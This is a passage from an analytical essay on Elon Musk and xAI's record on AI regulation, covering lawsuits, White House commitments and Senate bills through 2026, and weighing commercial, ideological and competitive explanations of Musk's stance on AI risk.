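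xAI went to court over a similar issue in California that December. A state law known as AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train their models. xAI called this a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. It argued that its datasets were valuable precisely because competitors could not see them. It also argued that forcing a company to publish such a summary violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

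In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He did not think xAI had shown it was likely to win, and he criticized its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI then asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn the decision, which it called "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026).

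California answered in July that the summaries help customers choose between products, so the law regulates only commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less strongly (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). A week later, the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in favour of more transparency about AI. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet.

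Trade secrets are a real concern, but OpenAI and Anthropic have them too, and both were working to comply with the law, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* by CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law. CAIDP also objects that xAI is claiming secrecy for material it collected from other people.

xAI next sued Colorado, on 9 April 2026, to block a state law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. The law mainly requires disclosure and steps to reduce risk, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over state's new AI law* (2026). xAI argued that the state would be forcing it to change Grok to fit official views on diversity and discrimination. It also complained about a "patchwork" of state rules (Insurance Journal, *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over State’s New AI Law*, 2026). Two weeks later the US Justice Department joined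 the case on xAI's side (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

X, which xAI owns, has also sued Minnesota over a law on election deepfakes and New York over a law requiring social networks to report how they moderate posts. But xAI does not appear to have challenged SB 53, which succeeded the broader SB 1047 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

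### Trump's order and the 2026 bills

In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an executive order on the most powerful AI models. The draft would have set up a voluntary review giving the government access to the models for up to 90 days before release, and it explicitly created no licensing requirement. Trump dropped the order on 21 May, the day he was due to sign it.

People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks had persuaded the White House to call off Trump's AI order, and that OpenAI had supported it. The Washington Post published a similar account, which Musk called false. He wrote that he still didn't know what was in the order and that the president "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* quotes his denial and a similar one from Meta.

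The claim that Musk helped to stop the order is plausible but unproven. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) puts Trump's conversations with all three men between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, so Musk's call could have come on Thursday, after Trump had made up his mind. One of Axios' sources said the main reason for stopping the order was that Trump "just hates regulation".

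Musk's denial is also awkward because, if it is true, he had been asking for AI oversight since 2014 but did not know what was in the main federal plan for it.

On 29 September Musk and other technology executives met Trump at the White House. xAI joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia in signing a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which promises strong internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as continued self-regulation. The commitment states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", but also that it may make sense to put the steps into law "over time".

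The same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board that could set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident threatened national security. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the request. He thought the bill gave the board too much power, and he was working on his own bill about catastrophic risk. Senator Josh Hawley wanted mandatory testing before release. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported all three positions.

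Musk does not appear to have said publicly whether he supports any of these plans. He would probably dislike Warner's, because 45 days is more than three times the longest review he proposed in July, and he wanted competitors to do the reviewing. His silence in the autumn of 2026, when senators were looking for industry support, contrasts with his endorsement of SB 1047 two years earlier.

| Date | Rule or proposal | Main concern | Response of Musk or xAI |
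|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Catastrophic harm | Supported it |
| July 2025 | EU code, safety chapter | Severe risks from advanced models | Signed |
| July 2025 | EU code, other chapters | Copyright and transparency | Did not sign |
| December 2025 | California's AB 2013 | Training data | Sued |
| April 2026 | Colorado's AI law | Unfair decisions about people | Sued |
| May 2026 | Trump's draft order | Security risks from advanced models | Reportedly opposed it; Musk denies this |
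| September 2026 | White House commitment | Safety, voluntarily | Signed |
| September 2026 | Warner's bill | Safety, by law | No known position |

Musk and xAI have mostly accepted rules about catastrophic risk and resisted rules about copyright, data and discrimination. Someone who fears extinction and thinks the other concerns are exaggerated would act like this. But the resisted rules would force xAI to reveal commercial information or change its product, while the safety rules it accepted have so far required little more than documents it already publishes. The main exception is SB 1047, which would have required much more.

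### Fear joined to confidence in himself

The explanation closest to Musk's own is that he fears AI, believes somebody will build it anyway, and trusts himself more than the alternatives. Isaacson's biography broadly supports this. Altman gave a less flattering version, telling *The New Yorker* in 2023 that Musk desperately wanted the world to be saved, "but only if he can be the one to save it".

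If this is right, Musk should have worried in private as well as in public, and he did. His 2016 emails to OpenAI's founders show that he was anxious about DeepMind, years before he had a chatbot to sell. He should also have wanted control, and in 2017 he asked for four board seats to his co-founders' three. His warnings should have continued when they became inconvenient, and to some extent they have. In 2024 he put the chance of AI going bad at 10% to 20%, and in 2026 he warned the jury in his case against OpenAI that AI "could kill us all", as the Future of Life Institute records. The second warning suited his case, but it was also odd for the head of an AI company to say this weeks before a share offering.

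xAI's record is difficult to reconcile with the idea that Musk thinks he is the safest person to be in charge. An owner who believed that should run the safest company, or at least try to. xAI instead had a tiny safety team for most of 2025, was late with its first model card and took the numbers out of its safety framework. Musk warns about extreme risks, but the institute found that the company's own communications do not discuss them.

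Musk could argue that making an AI honest and curious matters more for safety than having a large team or publishing long reports. That would excuse some of the missing documentation, but his theory would still need testing, and xAI has published no results on whether Grok would resist being shut down. His confidence in xAI also doesn't explain why his foundation, which has about $16 billion, has given so little to outside researchers working on the danger he fears most.

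### Warnings as a commercial strategy

OpenAI believes that Musk's attacks on it are mostly about competition. Others make a similar charge against the industry more broadly. According to the Future of Life Institute, Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, says that some large companies exaggerate existential risk to get regulations that would protect their market power and shut out smaller competitors. In September 2026 Sacks suspected OpenAI and Anthropic of doing the same. The day after the executives endorsed a slowdown, Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

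If Musk's motives were purely commercial, he would warn most when he was behind, aim his warnings at competitors and oppose any rule that cost him money. Much of the record since 2023 fits this pattern. He signed the pause letter while he was preparing an AI company that did not yet have a model to pause. He sued OpenAI as a donor and then tried to buy it. He wants competitors to inspect one another's models, which would give xAI an early look at the best of them.

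Musk and OpenAI may also have switched positions on regulation. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and Musk supported it. By May 2026 OpenAI supported Trump's order and was promoting state regulation, while xAI was suing two states and Musk was reportedly lobbying against the order. If the reports are right, a change in the danger probably doesn't explain Musk's switch, since models had become more capable in the meantime. His business had changed much more. In 2024 xAI was a year-old start-up, and by May 2026 it belonged to SpaceX, which was about to sell shares to the public.

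Commercial motives don't explain the early years well. Between 2012 and 2017 Musk had no product that competed with Google's AI, yet he spent tens of millions of dollars on a research grant programme and a nonprofit laboratory. Tesla may have gained some researchers and attention, but there were cheaper ways to get both. Commercial motives don't explain his support for SB 1047 well either. Compliance costs threaten a start-up trying to catch up more than they threaten Google, so his commercial interest was in keeping quiet or opposing the bill. He might have expected a veto and wanted to embarrass OpenAI, although nothing he is known to have said suggests this.

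Commercial interest is therefore a good explanation of when he attacks and whom, but a poor one of where his concern came from.

### Longtermism and the TESCREAL thesis

Some critics look to longtermism to explain Musk's record. This is the view that improving the far future is one of the most important moral tasks of our time, mainly because far more people may live then than are alive now. In 2022 Musk recommended *What We Owe the Future*, a defence of longtermism by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, and called it "a close match for my philosophy".

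The philosopher Émile Torres has written several essays on Musk and longtermism, a view Torres once held and now attacks. Torres argues that if the future could hold trillions of happy people, many in space or in computer simulations, almost any harm to people today can look small compared with a slightly better chance of reaching that future. On this reading, the settlement on Mars, the brain implants and the race to AGI are parts of one project, whose supporters can feel virtuous while they neglect people alive today.

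Torres widened the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper written with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team before founding her own research institute. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four movements aim to transform humanity through technology. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong.

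Gebru and Torres trace this group of movements back to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that the movements' dream of a technological utopia drives companies to build AGI. They place people who fear AGI in the same group as those who welcome it, because both expect it to decide humanity's future. They would also rather developers built systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test. They argue that nobody can say what it would mean to test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

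The thesis predicts that Musk would keep building AGI whatever the risk and treat present harms as minor. Parts of the record fit. He has described Mars as insurance against extinction. Six months after Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children, he told The Economist that the most likely result of continuing with AI was abundance for everyone. His lack of interest in rules on discrimination and copyright also fits.

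But longtermism does not recommend what Musk is doing. In *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper that longtermists often cite, Bostrom calculated what humanity loses by settling space later than it could. The loss is enormous, but extinction would be a far greater loss, because it would remove the whole future and not just the first part. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

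Musk puts the risk from AI at 10% to 20%. A consistent longtermist who believed that would accept a very long pause if it made AI even slightly safer, and would certainly press a stop button if one existed, whereas Musk has wondered whether people should. Torres could answer that Musk adopts longtermism's grand vision and ignores its calculations. That may well be true, but then the philosophy is mostly a flattering description of plans he already had, since he was talking about Mars long before MacAskill's book came out.

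People inside these movements reject the grouping. In a 2023 essay, James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh called the TESCREAL thesis a conspiracy theory and pointed out that many transhumanists are on the political left. In the magazine *Asterisk*, the writer Ozy Brennan objected in 2024 that the label groups together people who disagree about much, including whether to build AGI at all.

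Rationalists and effective altruists both have reason to say that Musk does not speak for them. Scott Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known Rationalists, have written some of the most detailed criticism of his plans. Alexander criticised OpenAI's openness, and both criticised xAI's plan for a curious AI. Effective altruists have the stronger reason, because many of them give mainly to global health, and DOGE helped to dismantle the US foreign aid agency in early 2025. GiveWell, a charity evaluator at the centre of the movement, then had to find emergency money for health programmes that had lost American funding.

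Gebru and Torres can fairly reply that movements with a common origin often quarrel, but that makes their thesis less useful here. If the same bundle of ideas leads Yudkowsky to demand that everyone stop building advanced AI and Musk to build some of the world's largest data centres, something else has to explain the difference.

### Pressure that any owner would face

Perhaps race dynamics, which Tegmark blames for the whole industry's haste, matter more than Musk's beliefs. On this view, any owner who wanted xAI to survive would have done roughly what Musk did, which was to warn about the race, join it, and offer to slow down only if everyone else did.

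Other companies have behaved similarly. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. It also found a gap between words and conduct at OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as xAI. Altman said in 2015 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world. He asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023, but in 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

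Amodei has openly made the same argument. According to Berkowitz, Amodei wrote in the essay Musk endorsed that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. This makes Musk's shift from wanting a regulator in 2014 to wanting a short review by competitors in 2026 look less like a personal failing.

Yet companies under the same pressure differ a great deal. The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a C+ and xAI an F, although both were competing for the same customers and chips. xAI's late start is a partial excuse, because a company that is catching up feels it has less time to spare. But Meta was also behind, and it rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Answering the institute's questionnaire or hiring ten more safety researchers would hardly have slowed xAI down.

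Competition also can't explain why Musk joined the AI race. He was already extremely rich and ran several other companies, and nobody forced him to help found OpenAI in 2015 and xAI in 2023.

The explanations account for the record best in combination. Fear and a high opinion of his own judgement probably got Musk into AI and made him insist on control. Competition then weakened his caution, as it did other people's, and commercial interest influenced whom he attacked and when. These factors do not explain the gap between xAI and its competitors, which is most likely due to Musk's own choices and his suspicion that safety work is a cover for censorship. Ideology explains the least, because it fits his ambitions better than his decisions. Much of this is inference. The case for his sincerity would be much stronger if he publicly backed a bill like Warner's.

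### Why sincerity would not settle the matter

Musk could be sincere and still make an AI catastrophe more likely. His effect on the risk depends on how likely xAI is to build AGI first, how much safer its AGI would be than a competitor's, and how much its presence speeds up other developers.

Some invented numbers illustrate how these effects interact. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15% if Musk stays out. If he enters, he has a 20% chance of reaching AGI first, and his version carries a 10% risk. If his entry hurries the others enough to raise their risk to 16%, the overall risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 16% = 14.8%, slightly lower than if he had stayed out. If their risk rises to 17%, the overall risk is 15.6%, which is higher. The break-even point is 16.25%, so in this example an increase of just 1.25 percentage points in the others' risk cancels the benefit of his entry. The calculation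 doesn't depend on his motives, but it does assume that xAI's AGI would be safer than the others', and xAI's record gives little reason to assume that.

Self-interest can also shape a sincere belief. Someone who would gain money, power and admiration if he were the right person to build AGI has a strong motive to believe he is, and he may not notice how that motive affects his thinking. Evidence that Musk believes his own account therefore does little to show that it is true.

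Bostrom and two colleagues described a related problem, the unilateralist's curse, in 2016. Suppose ten well-meaning people each consider whether founding another AI laboratory would make the world safer, and any of them could do it alone. If nine decide it would do harm and one decides it would help, the laboratory gets built. The founder will tend to be whoever overestimates the benefits most, even though all ten are sincere. Brockman and Sutskever came close to making this point in 2017, when they objected to Musk controlling AGI alone, whatever his intentions.
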